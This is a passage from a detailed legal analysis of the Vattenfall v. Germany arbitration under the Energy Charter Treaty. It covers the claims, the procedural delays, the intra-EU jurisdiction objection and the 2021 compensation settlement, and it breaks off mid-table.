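Germany can reply that police powers help define what counts as an expropriation, so a state that uses them properly has committed no breach and needs no exception. Under Article 26(6), tribunals must also apply "applicable rules and principles of international law" alongside the treaty. In the AET coal case, Germany argues in a pleading published by ICSID that the doctrine is a rule of customary international law, and in the later pleading reproduced by OGEL that it applies despite Article 24. The reply is coherent, but it answers only the expropriation claim. For the four claims under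 Article 10(1), Germany had to show that it had treated Vattenfall properly.

Article 19, on the environment, might have helped a little with that. It calls on states to "strive to take precautionary measures" against environmental damage, and it covers the whole energy cycle, including the closure of plants. The wording is too weak to override a promise to investors, but a tribunal could still use it when deciding whether an investor should have expected tighter rules or whether a precaution was reasonable.

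### Obligations entered into

The last sentence of Article 10(1) is an umbrella clause, in which a state promises to keep the specific obligations it has entered into with an investor. It can turn a broken contract into a breach of international law. Some states thought this went too far, and four of them refused to let investors arbitrate over the clause. Bernasconi-Osterwalder and Hoffmann note that Germany was not one of the four.

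To use the clause, Vattenfall had to identify an obligation that Germany owed specifically to it. The June 2000 agreement was an obvious candidate, since the government had negotiated it with the utilities and it set how much electricity each named reactor could still generate. Germany filed a separate expert report on the agreement by Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the Constitutional Court. The report isn't public, but Germany probably argued that the agreement was political rather than legally binding, and that a government's promise cannot limit parliament's power to legislate.

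Even if the agreement was binding, Germany had partly kept it, since the 2002 volumes remained. The 13th Amendment took away the freedom to use them at Krümmel and Brunsbüttel without a deadline. Vattenfall could argue that this freedom was the most important part of the agreement, because without it the company had volumes it could neither use nor easily sell.

The 2010 extension was probably a weaker basis for the claim. Bernasconi-Osterwalder and Hoffmann thought Vattenfall might rely on the extension deal of September 2010 as a commitment to the company. However, the extension itself was an ordinary statute for all 17 reactors. The related contract of January 2011 was specific to the operators, but its main obligation fell on them, not on Germany.

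Tribunals are reluctant to treat general legislation as a promise to one investor. Philip Morris argued that Uruguay had undertaken obligations by registering its trademarks. The tribunal had to decide whether a right under the general law was a unique commitment, according to the digest in ICSID's *Philip Morris Brands Sàrl, Philip Morris Products S.A. and Abal Hermanos S.A* (2021), and it rejected the claim. Germany takes an even narrower view in the AET case, arguing that the ECT's umbrella clause covers only contracts.

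### Fair and equitable treatment

Investors win more often on fair and equitable treatment than on expropriation, partly because they don't have to prove a near-total loss. Tribunals use this vague standard against arbitrary or inconsistent conduct, but mainly to protect "legitimate expectations", meaning what an investor could reasonably rely on when it invested.

What an investor may expect from a state depends heavily on the tribunal. In *Tecmed v. Mexico*, a case about a waste landfill, the tribunal wrote that a foreign investor expects the state to act "free from ambiguity and totally transparently", so that it can know in advance all the rules governing its investment. Few governments could meet that standard, and although the tribunal in *MTD v. Chile* followed it, others have left states more room to change their laws. The ECT's wording somewhat favours investors, since Article 10(1)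 also contains the words "stable" and "favourable" to describe investment conditions.

Hobér, speaking for Vattenfall, opened the hearing by saying that Germany had revoked rights granted six months earlier in the 2010 extension. Vattenfall also said that it had invested some 700 million euros in Krümmel and Brunsbüttel in recent years, expecting both to return to service.

The dates make this account less convincing. Krümmel's first repairs ran from 2007 to 2009, before the extension existed, so Vattenfall can't have relied on it when spending that part of the money. It could have relied on the 2002 law, which set no closing dates, and that expectation was older and better founded. Vattenfall had acquired its reactor stakes through the Hamburg utility HEW around the turn of the century, when the government was already negotiating the phase-out. It knew that the reactors would have a limited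 life, but it had reason to think that the limit would be an amount of electricity and not a date.

Germany could cite the history of nuclear power in its defence. Germans had fought over it for decades, and a careful investor in late 2010 would have seen that another election or a serious accident could reverse the extension. In the Philip Morris case, the tribunal considered whether makers of harmful products should expect progressively tougher regulation, and found no breach of the company's legitimate expectations. Reactors differed from cigarettes in that Germany had licensed them and wanted their electricity, but their owners had also long known that the public might stop tolerating the risk.

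Konrad also argued that parliament had protected the owners' financial interests by ensuring they could use up their old electricity volumes. This was Germany's best argument that it had treated the owners fairly, but it was stronger against E.ON, which had running reactors in which to use the volumes, than against Vattenfall. The Constitutional Court later found the arrangement inadequate for Krümmel, though its ruling did not bind the tribunal.

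### Unreasonable or discriminatory measures

Under Article 10(1), a measure need only impair an investment "in any way", so Vattenfall could easily show harm. It then had to prove that the 13th Amendment was either unreasonable or discriminatory. On the first day of the hearing, the presiding arbitrator, Albert Jan van den Berg, put the central question on reasonableness to Konrad. He asked how the ECT would treat the amendment if no sound risk analysis supported it and parliament had passed it only because the public had come to find nuclear power too frightening.

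Konrad first objected that the question implied the public was wrong. Van den Berg replied that he was asking about a change in perception, whether right or wrong. She then answered that public attitudes are a legitimate reason to change the law. People once accepted the dumping of acid and nuclear material at sea, she said, but no longer do. In any case, she argued, parliament had decided in 2002 to leave nuclear power, and the 2011 law had only changed how it would do so.

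On the final day, Hobér said that public perception "plays no role at all under international law", either as a defence or as an excuse. He distinguished it from the public interest, which Article 13 recognises as a condition of lawful expropriation. He said that elections were coming and the government had wanted to please the voters. Konrad had already dismissed the complaint that the law was "political". She argued that a democracy is supposed to be political, and that the arbitrators' job was to apply the treaty, not to second-guess parliament's mandate.

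Van den Berg called his question hypothetical, but it was close to what the Reactor Safety Commission and the ethics commission had told the government in 2011. Hobér still went too far, because how much danger to tolerate is partly a question of values, and elected legislators may answer it differently after seeing an accident in a technologically advanced country. Konrad relied on 2002, but even if Germany had settled the principle of the phase-out by then, it still had to explain why Krümmel had to close at once.

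Vattenfall also looked for evidence of the government's motives. In April 2016 the tribunal allowed the company to request documents about an interview that Chancellor Angela Merkel had given the previous November. Germany produced transcripts, and in June the tribunal admitted them as evidence over Germany's objection. Their contents are not public. Vattenfall presumably hoped to show that politics rather than safety had driven the phase-out.

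The discrimination claim was weak if it meant discrimination against foreigners. As Bernasconi-Osterwalder and Hoffmann pointed out at the time, the law treated E.ON, the German co-owner, the same way. The closing order does not mention a claim under Article 10(7), which promises foreign investors treatment as good as that of local ones. Vattenfall had a better argument that the law discriminated between reactors, because Parliament had listed them individually and treated Krümmel more harshly than similar plants. Germany could answer that closing Krümmel, which was already off the grid, would disturb the electricity supply least. That is a rational reason to close Krümmel first, but not to make its owner bear the cost.

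### Constant protection and security

The last claim seems the weakest. States originally made this promise to protect investors from physical harm such as riots, looting or attacks by soldiers, and nobody had attacked the reactors. Some tribunals have extended it to legal security, meaning a stable and predictable legal framework, and Vattenfall probably relied on that wider reading. It could cite the ECT's strong wording, "most constant". But on that reading, the claim raised much the same question as the fair and equitable treatment claim, so it was unlikely to succeed if that one failed.

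### The nuclear fuel tax

Vattenfall's complaint also covered a tax on nuclear fuel. Germany introduced it in 2011, at about the same time as the lifetime extension, and kept it after withdrawing the extension. From the operators' point of view, they had lost the longer operating lives and still had to pay the tax.

On 10 January 2013, Germany asked the tribunal to dismiss two fuel tax claims early under Rule 41(5) of ICSID's arbitration rules, which lets a tribunal reject a claim that is "manifestly without legal merit". The arbitrators heard the objection in Washington that June and rejected it on 2 July 2013. They found only that the claims were not obviously hopeless and needed fuller argument from both sides.

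Germany's objection was serious because Article 21 of the ECT exempts most taxes from the treaty, including all the promises in Article 10(1). Article 13 still applies to them, so an investor can argue that a tax amounts to expropriation. That question must first go to the tax authorities of the countries concerned, which have six months to try to resolve it. The tribunal may consider their conclusion on expropriation but need not follow it.

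An expropriation claim over the fuel tax would have been difficult. A tax normally takes part of a company's income and leaves the business running, and Krümmel and Brunsbüttel were already not running. The tax mattered more directly at Brokdorf, but it affected the valuation of all three plants because Vattenfall's expert calculated what they would have been worth without the 13th Amendment and the tax. At the end of the 2016 hearing, Konrad was still arguing that the tribunal had no jurisdiction over the tax claims.

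In a decision published on 7 June 2017, Germany's Constitutional Court struck down the tax because the federal parliament had lacked the power to impose it, and the operators got their money back. Vattenfall told the tribunal two days later. The claim over the tax, which Germany had failed to get dismissed in 2013, had now lost much of its financial importance. The two sides spent the summer arguing about how the refunds to Brokdorf should change the damages, and whether Vattenfall had to disclose the interest as well.

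### What the tribunal could have ordered

Vattenfall asked for money and did not ask the tribunal to reopen its reactors. Investors sometimes ask for more than money. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2016), Philip Morris wanted Uruguay to repeal its tobacco rules and pay about 25 million dollars. It got neither, and the tribunal in that case ordered it to pay 7 million dollars towards Uruguay's legal costs.

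The ECT does not limit tribunals to awarding damages. Article 26(8) guarantees a state the option of paying damages instead of another remedy only when the award concerns a measure of a "sub-national government or authority". Vattenfall's earlier case concerned such a measure, a water permit that Hamburg's environmental authority had issued for the company's coal plant there. The 13th Amendment was a federal law, so the guarantee did not apply.

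An order to repeal the amendment was never likely. The ICSID Convention obliges other member states to enforce only the financial part of an award, so Vattenfall could not have used their courts to restart a reactor. The arbitrators also saw the case as being about "whether owners of nuclear power plants should receive compensation".

At the October 2016 hearing, Hobér put the total damages at about 5.7 billion euros, a billion more than the figure in UNCTAD's register, probably because of interest. Konrad argued that Germany would owe nothing even if it had breached the treaty, because Vattenfall had failed to prove any financial harm to its business as a whole.

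## Why did nine years of arbitration end without a ruling on liability?

The tribunal never ruled on liability because Vattenfall and Germany settled first. It had heard the whole dispute in October 2016 and came close to a decision several times over the next four years, but new court judgments, arguments about damages and late questions from the arbitrators repeatedly delayed the ruling.

| When | What the tribunal proposed or expected | What happened instead |
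|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | A possible split between liability and damages | Neither side asked for one |
| December 2017 | A decision in the first quarter of 2018 | In March 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a similar kind of arbitration |
| June 2018 | A ruling in autumn 2018 | The tribunal asked eight more questions in October, and Germany tried to remove all three arbitrators |
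| April 2019 | A ruling on jurisdiction and liability before any more work on damages | Germany objected, and the tribunal dropped the plan |
| December 2020 | Last written arguments by 23 April 2021 | The parties suspended the case on 11 March 2021 |

In their closing order, published by ICSID, the arbitrators attributed the "extraordinary length" of the case to its complexity and the parties' conduct. They did not mention their own considerable part in the delay. Work on the case continued until March 2021 except during three formal suspensions totalling about eight months, one while Vattenfall replaced an arbitrator and two while ICSID considered Germany's requests to remove the tribunal.

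### Four years to the first hearing

Daniel Price's resignation in January 2013 stopped the case for about six weeks. Written pleadings took up most of the next three and a half years. Vattenfall filed its main claim in September 2013, Germany answered in August 2014, and a second round lasted until July 2016. Vattenfall submitted 14 expert reports with its second-round reply, on subjects from the reactors' technical condition to treaty law.

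When it filed its answer in August 2014, Germany asked the tribunal to decide jurisdiction first. Deciding jurisdiction separately can save years if the state wins, because the parties never have to argue about breach or damages, but it adds a needless round of proceedings if the state loses. The tribunal refused about two weeks later. It offered to separate liability from damages instead, but neither side accepted.

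The arbitrators planned to decide everything together, so any dispute about the sums would also delay the ruling on liability, and the sums kept changing.

### How open were the proceedings?

Only parts of the Vattenfall case were public, but it was still more open than the process that campaigners against investment arbitration object to, in which a few private arbitrators decide claims on public money behind closed doors.

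The arbitration ran under ICSID's 2006 rules, which allowed a public hearing only if neither side objected. In August 2016 the tribunal asked the parties to agree on some public access and suggested a delayed video stream. The parties agreed to stream the October hearing except for its confidential parts. Vattenfall initially insisted that no video remain online afterwards, but later accepted that the first and last days could stay on ICSID's website. ICSID also published video of the second hearing, in November 2020. The tribunal ruled that those recordings would come down 120 days after the case ended, a deadline that fell in March 2022.

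ICSID did not publish the main pleadings, though it published the tribunal's decisions on the fuel tax objection and on EU law, the rulings on Germany's attempts to remove the arbitrators, and the closing order. In early 2014 the tribunal issued four orders about the confidentiality of documents from Vattenfall. The argument was partly about whether the environment ministry of Schleswig-Holstein, the state where the reactors stood, had to certify that it had destroyed or returned its copies after the case. In January 2020 the tribunal refused to let Germany use Vattenfall's filings from the Hamburg dispute with E.ON in German proceedings.

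### New German judgments

Germany's Constitutional Court delivered its judgment on the 13th Amendment on 6 December 2016, less than seven weeks after the arbitration hearing had ended. The arbitrators could hardly ignore it, because any compensation parliament paid in response, for example, would reduce Vattenfall's loss.

The tribunal asked both sides for their views and for an agreed English translation. They could not agree on one, so each filed its own in March 2017. Vattenfall then asked the tribunal to strike out Germany's version because the translator was not certified, but the tribunal declined. The parties also argued until April 2017 over corrections to the hearing transcript, including corrections of the interpreters' mistakes. In May the tribunal sent them a list of questions about the judgment.

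The Constitutional Court's fuel tax decision in June 2017 required new expert reports on damages. The parties filed their last post-hearing arguments in September, eleven months after the hearing. That December, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, the tribunal told them it was "making progress in the drafting" and expected to decide early in 2018.

Germany kept trying to add evidence. In December 2017 it asked to file three documents about Brokdorf's closing date, in February 2018 one about safety and maintenance at Brunsbüttel, and in May 2018 three letters from E.ON about the market for electricity volumes. The tribunal refused each time, because so late in the case it would admit new documents only in exceptional circumstances. It added that the letters would not help resolve the parties' main disagreement about damages, which was whether to use an "ex-ante" valuation, based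 only on what a buyer could have known when the state acted, or an "ex-post" valuation, which also uses what happened later.

The EU court's judgment of 6 March 2018 interrupted the drafting of the award. The tribunal asked for comments the next day and decided on 31 August that the judgment did not remove its jurisdiction. Meanwhile, the German parliament had passed the 16th Amendment, which Germany said carried out the Constitutional Court's ruling, and the parties commented on the amendment in August and September.

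### Eight late questions and a request to remove the tribunal

On 26 October 2018, two years after the hearing, the tribunal sent the parties eight questions. Seven were about jurisdiction over Vattenfall's German companies, and one was about the later valuation date. The tribunal invited new factual and expert evidence only on the valuation date.

Germany responded on 12 November by asking ICSID to disqualify all three arbitrators. It argued that they were helping Vattenfall formulate its claims and fix weaknesses in them when the company could no longer do so itself, and that they had treated the two sides unequally over new documents. To succeed, Germany had to show a "manifest lack" of the qualities that the ICSID Convention requires of arbitrators, which include independent judgment.

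Germany had some reason to feel badly treated. The tribunal had refused its documents three times as too late, then reopened the evidence on damages on its own initiative five months after the last refusal. But most of the tribunal's questions were a risk to Vattenfall, which stood to recover less if its German companies could not claim. The arbitrators' letter cited a passage in Germany's post-hearing submission for the question on the valuation date.

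Mantilla Blanco (2020) recounts that Germany complained that ICSID had prejudged the request, after ICSID's secretary-general said publicly that it was hard to grasp the idea of its arbitrators being biased. ICSID denied this but asked Siblesz at the Permanent Court of Arbitration for an outside opinion.

Siblesz recommended rejecting the challenge to the arbitrators in March 2019. According to a later recommendation from the Permanent Court of Arbitration, he thought that neither the request for more argument nor the refusal of Germany's documents suggested that the arbitrators intended to favour one side. ICSID rejected the challenge two days later, after the case had been at a standstill for nearly four months.

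### The abandoned ruling on liability

Once the case resumed, the question about the valuation date caused most of the delay. Vattenfall thought the adjustment was straightforward and filed its figures within weeks. Germany said it would need at least six months to update its whole valuation and might then want another hearing.

On 19 April 2019 the tribunal proposed to rule first on jurisdiction and liability, using the answers to the seven legal questions, and to return to damages only if it found that Germany had broken the treaty. Vattenfall accepted, saying that the first ruling could come "without substantial delay". Germany objected strongly, arguing that liability and damages were intertwined. It also questioned whether the tribunal could propose a split that neither side had requested, after a hearing that had already covered damages.

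The objection had some merit, since the expropriation claim depended partly on how much value Vattenfall had lost. The claims about unfair or unreasonable treatment depended on it much less. Vattenfall also pointed out that the ICSID Convention did not require both sides to consent to a split.

The tribunal nevertheless gave up the plan on 6 May. The next day Vattenfall offered to withdraw its new figures so that the arbitrators could decide on the older evidence, but Germany and the tribunal both refused. The parties filed their last answers on the seven legal questions on 12 June 2019. If the tribunal had kept to its plan, it could have ruled on liability soon afterwards, well before the settlement.

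### Recalculating the damages

In June 2019 Vattenfall told the tribunal about a settlement with E.ON that would let Vattenfall sell some of Krümmel's unused electricity volumes. Vattenfall's damages experts had previously counted these volumes as worthless. A year earlier, Germany had asked to file E.ON's letters about the market for such volumes, but the tribunal had refused.

Vattenfall had to deduct what it earned from its claim, so each sale meant a new calculation. It filed six:

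| Updated claim | Reason for the deduction |
|---|---|
| August 2019 | First sale of Krümmel's volumes, 10 TWh |
| February 2020 | 6 TWh |
| March 2020 | 5 TWh |
| October 2020 | 3 TWh |
| November 2020 | Salvaged reactor parts |
| January 2021 | 15 TWh, for use at Brokdorf, Grohnde and Isar 2 |

The sales came to 39 TWh, more than two fifths of Krümmel's remaining electricity allowance when the law closed it. They reduced the claim but gave the parties more to dispute. Germany wanted the full settlement with E.ON, the Hamburg court files and regular reports on Vattenfall's negotiations. In September 2019 the tribunal ordered Vattenfall to hand over its own court filings and to disclose future sales.

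In the same order, the arbitrators noted that the parties' letters contained "very serious accusations of conspiracy, manipulation of the arbitration proceedings" and bad faith. They told both sides to provide evidence if they wished to maintain these accusations. Germany did so that November, accusing Vattenfall, its lawyers and several of its experts of bad faith. Vattenfall answered in February 2020, and the closing order records no ruling on the matter.

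### A second request and a hearing by video

The tribunal had scheduled a hearing on the new damages figures for June 2020. When the pandemic closed borders that spring, it decided to hold the hearing by video. Germany asked for a postponement so that the parties could meet in person, but the tribunal declined.

The award in *PV Investors v. Spain* also became public in March 2020, along with Brower's October 2014 dissent on local subsidiaries and Article 26(7). Germany had not previously known about the dissent.

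On 16 April Germany again asked ICSID to remove the whole tribunal. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, Germany complained that Brower should have disclosed the opinion and that the arbitrators had held "illicit deliberations" about a case the parties knew nothing of. It also objected to the video hearing and to a timetable it called impossible during the pandemic. Germany later added Brower's comments on the request as a further ground.

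The complaint about Brower was the most serious. When the arbitrators asked their questions about Article 26(7) in 2018, one of them had already taken a position on the clause, and the parties could not read that position. Germany might have argued differently had it known. But arbitrators, like judges, often meet the same legal question in several cases, and a view on the law is not a bias towards a party. David Malpass, then president of the World Bank and chair of ICSID's administrative council, rejected the request on 8 July after Siblesz had reviewed it.

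The request had stopped the case for almost three months, and the June dates had passed. The hearing took place by video from 21 to 27 November 2020 and dealt only with the valuation date. Nine days before it began, the Constitutional Court published a decision on the 16th Amendment, so the parties had to comment on another German ruling.

### Suspension, discontinuance and costs

On 11 March 2021, four weeks before their final written arguments were due, Vattenfall and Germany jointly asked the tribunal to suspend the case immediately. They signed the settlement contract on 25 March. On 1 November, after it had taken effect, Vattenfall asked the tribunal to end the case, and Germany agreed the same day. Under ICSID's rules, a tribunal must discontinue a case when one party asks it to and the other doesn't object, so the arbitrators could no longer rule on liability, even if they had already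 drafted a decision. They issued the closing order on 9 November.

It isn't clear that either side gained from the delay. Vattenfall waited years for its money, and the longer the case ran, the more interest Germany would probably have owed on any award.

Tribunals can order the losing side to pay the winner's legal costs, but under the settlement each side paid its own legal costs and half of the tribunal's costs. The closing order gives no amounts, but the attendance list for October 2016 suggests how large the effort was. Germany sent five outside lawyers, eight testifying experts and 16 officials to Washington. The officials came from five federal ministries, the Chancellery and the network regulator.

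### What the EU court had held

The tribunal's most important ruling was on the intra-EU objection, the argument that an investor from one EU state may not bring a treaty arbitration against another (ICSID, *Decision on the Achmea Issue*, 2018).

Achmea, a Dutch insurer, had taken Slovakia to arbitration under a treaty between the Netherlands and the former Czechoslovakia. The tribunal sat in Frankfurt, so German courts could review its award, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court whether the treaty's arbitration clause was compatible with EU law. On 6 March 2018 the EU court ruled that it was not.

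The EU court reasoned that a tribunal under the treaty might have to interpret EU law, because the treaty required it to take account of the law in force in the country concerned. National courts can refer questions about EU law to the EU court, which keeps interpretation uniform across the member states. An arbitral tribunal cannot do this because it is not a national court. National courts check only a few points when they review an arbitral award, so disputes involving EU law could be settled without ever reaching the EU court.

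The judgment's effect on the ECT was uncertain. The judges ruled out clauses "such as" the one in the Dutch-Slovak treaty, which suggested that the ruling applied broadly. But they also stressed that member states had made that treaty without the EU, whereas the EU is a party to the ECT.

### Why Germany objected so late

The European Commission had raised the same problem in the Vattenfall case three years earlier. In July 2015 it asked to make a submission as a non-party, and the tribunal agreed. In April 2016 Germany only asked the arbitrators to assess the point on their own initiative, and that August it wrote that the Commission's arguments "are not the arguments of Respondent". Germany did not raise the objection itself until April 2018, six years into the case.

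Germany said the Achmea judgment had created a new situation. Germany may also have hesitated to attack a treaty that protected German companies elsewhere in the EU. Vattenfall called the delay deliberate and said nothing had really changed, since the EU treaties contained the same provisions as in 2012.

The arbitrators accepted the objection as timely. They reasoned that even if the law was old, the judgment was a new fact, and Germany had relied on it as soon as the tribunal invited comments. They added that they would have examined their jurisdiction anyway. The decision was generous to Germany, which could have made the argument years earlier, but if the tribunal had ignored a doubt about its own powers, its award might have been defective.

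### Did EU law govern the tribunal's jurisdiction?

Germany's argument began with Article 26(6) of the ECT, which requires tribunals to decide "the issues in dispute" under the treaty and applicable international law. Germany said that this law included EU law, and that EU law ranks above the ECT between EU members. The arbitrators answered that "the issues in dispute" are alleged breaches of the promises in Part III. They said their jurisdiction depended instead on the offer to arbitrate in Article 26, interpreted under the ordinary rules for treaties.

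The Commission relied on Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which the Philip Morris tribunal had used to apply the police powers doctrine. It argued that the ECT, read in light of EU law, contained no offer by Germany to arbitrate with Swedish investors.

Vattenfall replied that EU law is a separate legal order, not international law. The arbitrators disagreed on this point. They reasoned that the EU treaties are international law because they are agreements between states, and that the EU court's interpretation of them is therefore international law too.

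The arbitrators would not let EU law override the text of Article 26. They held that other rules can help to explain a treaty's words but cannot contradict them. Otherwise, the same words would mean different things for Swedish and Swiss investors in Germany. They also found no clear rule about the ECT in the Achmea judgment. Advocate General Wathelet, an adviser to the EU court, had distinguished the ECT from bilateral treaties, and the judges had not commented on the distinction.

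The Commission's best reply is that the problem identified in Achmea does not depend on how many states have signed a treaty. An ECT tribunal cannot refer questions to the EU court either, and national courts have even less power to review ICSID awards than they had to review the Achmea award, which was made in Frankfurt. The arbitrators' reasoning supports this reply, because if the EU treaties are international law, an ECT tribunal might have to apply them to the merits under Article 26(6), which is close to what had worried the EU court. However, the arbitrators left open whether Article 26(6) covers treaties. In September 2021 the EU court extended its Achmea ruling to the ECT.

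### Was Sweden "another Contracting Party"?

On a plain reading of Article 26 it was, since Germany and Sweden had each signed the ECT.

The European Commission argued that Vattenfall's investment was not international under the treaty, because the EU was itself a member. The treaty defines the "Area" of an organisation like the EU as the areas of its member states. On the Commission's reading, a Swedish investment in Germany was therefore inside the territory of a single party, the EU, just as a Bavarian company's investment in Hamburg is inside Germany.

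The arbitrators pointed out that the treaty defines an "Area" for states as well as for the EU, and that neither definition cancels the other, so Germany did not lose its own territory when the EU joined. They also cited a statement on the treaty's arbitration clause in which the EU said that it and its members would decide between them who should respond to a claim by an investor of "another Contracting Party". The Commission took "another" to mean a country outside the EU, but the arbitrators found nothing in the statement to support this.

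The Commission's argument from history is stronger than its argument from the definitions, but the arbitrators' position is still more convincing. The Commission told the tribunal that the EU and its members had negotiated as a single bloc, and that the treaty was meant to govern energy relations with Russia and eastern Europe. The main political aim was East-West co-operation. But the treaty's statement of purpose refers to long-term energy co-operation in general, and a treaty can protect more investors than its drafters mainly had in mind.

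### The missing disconnection clause

When the EU and its members join a treaty together, they sometimes add a "disconnection clause", under which the treaty does not apply between EU members. They used one as early as 1988, in a convention on tax matters. The EU proposed such a clause during the ECT negotiations, but the final text does not contain it.

The arbitrators concluded that the treaty was meant to apply between EU members. The states that negotiated it had included a special rule for conflicts with the treaty on Svalbard, an Arctic archipelago, so they could have written an exception for EU members too.

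The Commission answered that a disconnection clause is unnecessary because EU law governs relations between EU members anyway, especially when the EU itself has joined the treaty. That is hard to reconcile with the EU's request for one. A safer argument is that negotiators drop clauses for many reasons, so dropping this one does not prove that they agreed to its opposite. Even so, investors and countries outside the EU could read only the final text, which contained no exception.

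### Which treaty prevails in a conflict?

Germany and the Commission also argued that, if the treaties did conflict, EU law must take precedence. The arbitrators answered this argument, although they doubted that there was a conflict, since the EU provisions in Achmea deal with the EU's court system and not with investment.

Under the Vienna Convention, a later treaty generally prevails over an earlier one on the same subject between the same states. The Commission said that Germany and Sweden had reaffirmed the EU treaties since ratifying the ECT. The arbitrators replied that the relevant EU provisions dated back to the 1957 Treaty of Rome and had mostly just been renumbered.

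The Commission also relied on Article 351 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which preserves certain older agreements between EU members and outside countries. It inferred that agreements between EU members are not protected in this way, but the arbitrators found no such rule in the text.

The arbitrators relied instead on Article 16 of the ECT, which provides that when members have another agreement on the same subject, neither agreement may take away a provision that is "more favourable to the Investor", including the right to arbitrate. They called this an "insurmountable obstacle" to Germany's argument.

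The Commission said that Article 16 only guides interpretation and cannot settle a conflict. The arbitrators' reasoning also has some tension, because Article 16 applies only to agreements on the same subject, and they did not think the EU provisions shared the treaty's subject. They argued in the alternative that there is no conflict if the subjects differ, and that Article 16 protects the investor if they are the same.

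Another criticism is that states make treaties and can normally change them among themselves, and that Japan would lose nothing if Germany and Sweden stopped allowing claims against each other. The Vienna Convention lets some of a treaty's members make such changes between themselves, but only if the treaty does not prohibit them, and the arbitrators thought Article 16 did. They also could not identify exactly what the EU states were supposed to have changed. The arbitrators wrote that if those states saw a conflict with EU law, it was up to them to fix it, and not for a tribunal to redraft the treaty.

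### Why the tribunal left enforcement aside

Germany warned that paying an award would breach EU law. It also argued that Vattenfall was breaking EU law by continuing the case, and that Sweden was responsible because it owned the company. The arbitrators declined to rule on either point. They recognised a duty to try to produce an enforceable award, but held that they had an equal duty to carry out the task the ECT gave them, and that enforcement was a separate matter.

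The tribunal's position was reasonable, because if the risk of non-payment removed jurisdiction, a state could defeat a claim by making clear that it would not pay. But Vattenfall still had to worry about that risk. The arbitrators had considered what ECT members had promised investors, while the EU court had considered what EU members were allowed to promise each other. Both could be right, in which case an award would be valid under the ECT but perhaps impossible to collect inside the EU.

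Both sides had a reason to negotiate. Vattenfall might win and then spend years trying to get paid, while Germany could still face enforcement in courts outside the EU, which would apply the ICSID Convention rather than EU law.

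## How was the settlement of 2.4 billion euros worked out?

Germany paid Vattenfall and RWE 33.22 euros for each MWh that the 2002 law had allowed them to generate but that they no longer could. These payments made up most of the 2.4 billion euros, and the rest, a much smaller sum, was for wasted investments. Vattenfall's treaty claim was based on the value of its reactors and was more than three times what the company received.

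### Why Vattenfall got less than it had claimed

Vattenfall claimed 4.7 billion euros, and by the 2016 hearing its lawyer put the total at about 5.7 billion. The claim covered what its three reactors would have been worth without the 13th Amendment and the nuclear fuel tax, so it included the extra electricity volumes that parliament had granted in 2010. It also included E.ON's shares of Krümmel and Brunsbüttel, because Vattenfall wanted the two operating partnerships to recover their losses in full.

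On paper, the unused generation allowances came to roughly 294 TWh. The two closed reactors had about 99 TWh left from their 2002 allowances and another 165 TWh from 2010, and Vattenfall's one-fifth share of Brokdorf's extra volume was about 29 TWh. The settlement compensated Vattenfall for 48 TWh, about a sixth of the total.

The original claim works out at about 16 euros per MWh, half the settlement price. The comparison is crude because the claim used 2011 values and the settlement used 2021 values. But it suggests that Vattenfall received less than it claimed because Germany paid for far less electricity, not because the price was low.

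### What the Constitutional Court required

The Constitutional Court's judgment of December 2016 excluded the electricity volumes added in 2010 from the calculation. According to the settlement bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Achtzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (2021), the court ruled that parliament could treat Fukushima as a reason to speed up the phase-out, cancel the 2010 extension and set closing dates, without owing the owners compensation for the cancelled volumes as such.

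The Court did find two faults. Some utilities had invested in their reactors between 28 October 2010 and 16 March 2011, relying on the extension, and the 13th Amendment made those investments worthless without offering compensation. The other fault concerned the 2002 volumes, which the Court gave stronger protection because they belonged to a transitional scheme that operators were supposed to be able to rely on.

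That protection was limited, because an owner whose reactor closed with volume left over had to accept using it in another reactor of the same group, or in one it partly owned, in proportion to its share. E.ON and EnBW had enough running reactors to do this, but Vattenfall and RWE did not. The judges considered it unreasonable for these two to lose their leftover volume while their competitors could use theirs.

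RWE's surplus came from Mülheim-Kärlich, a reactor that had stood idle since 1988 because of a flawed licensing procedure. The 2002 law still gave RWE an electricity volume for the reactor. In return, RWE dropped a damages suit against the state of Rhineland-Palatinate and withdrew its licence application.

The Court gave parliament until 30 June 2018 to fix both faults and left the method open. Parliament could have let certain reactors run longer, which would have cost the budget less, but the government rejected this because it wanted nuclear power to end as early as possible. The remaining option was to pay the owners compensation. The Court did not set an amount and said that compensation need not equal the full value of what the owners had lost, a point the federal environment ministry repeated in a report to a parliamentary committee (BMU 2021).

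### The law of 2018

Parliament's first attempt was the 16th Amendment of July 2018. It promised the licence holders of Krümmel, Brunsbüttel and Mülheim-Kärlich reasonable compensation for any volume they had neither used nor transferred by the end of 2022. According to Vattenfall's (2021) comments on the later bill, the government expected this to cost in the high hundreds of millions of euros.

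Vattenfall's companies went back to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in September 2020 that the amendment had never taken effect. Its start depended on a notice from the European Commission. A letter from the Commission arrived on 4 July 2018, according to a case summary by Alpmann Schmidt (2021), a publisher for law students, but the judges held that this had not brought the law into force. EnBW, RWE and E.ON's nuclear subsidiary PreussenElektra had meanwhile applied for compensation under the amendment.

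The judges added that the amendment would have been inadequate anyway. It required owners to show they had seriously tried to sell their volumes on reasonable terms, but owners could not know at the time which terms would later count as reasonable. They would have had to accept a possibly bad offer or risk ending up with nothing.

The judges also saw a risk in how the amendment handled shared ownership. It limited compensation to half of Krümmel's unused volume and two thirds of Brunsbüttel's, to match Vattenfall's stakes. But the money would have gone to operating partnerships in which E.ON also had a stake. If Krümmel had ended with 20,000 GWh unused, for example, the state would have paid for 10,000 GWh. If Vattenfall then had to split that payment equally with E.ON, it would have kept the value of only 5,000 GWh.

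The government found it unclear how any new law could solve this and thought the utilities would probably challenge one they had not agreed to, so it negotiated with them. The bill puts the state's cost for the talks at 35,316 euros, assuming three five-hour meetings with six officials, each of whom needed 25 hours to prepare for each meeting.

### Dividing the volumes between Vattenfall and E.ON

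The settlement contract of 25 March 2021, printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, deals with shared ownership first. Vattenfall and PreussenElektra used their ownership stakes to divide the volumes that Krümmel and Brunsbüttel had left in August 2011. Each company could then use or sell its part without paying the partnership for it. They still disagreed about whether an owner had a legal right to a share, and the contract expressly leaves that question open.

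PreussenElektra received 47,789 GWh and Vattenfall 51,456 GWh. The table breaks down Vattenfall's share to show how much of it the company had no use for.

| Vattenfall's volumes (GWh) | Krümmel | Brunsbüttel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
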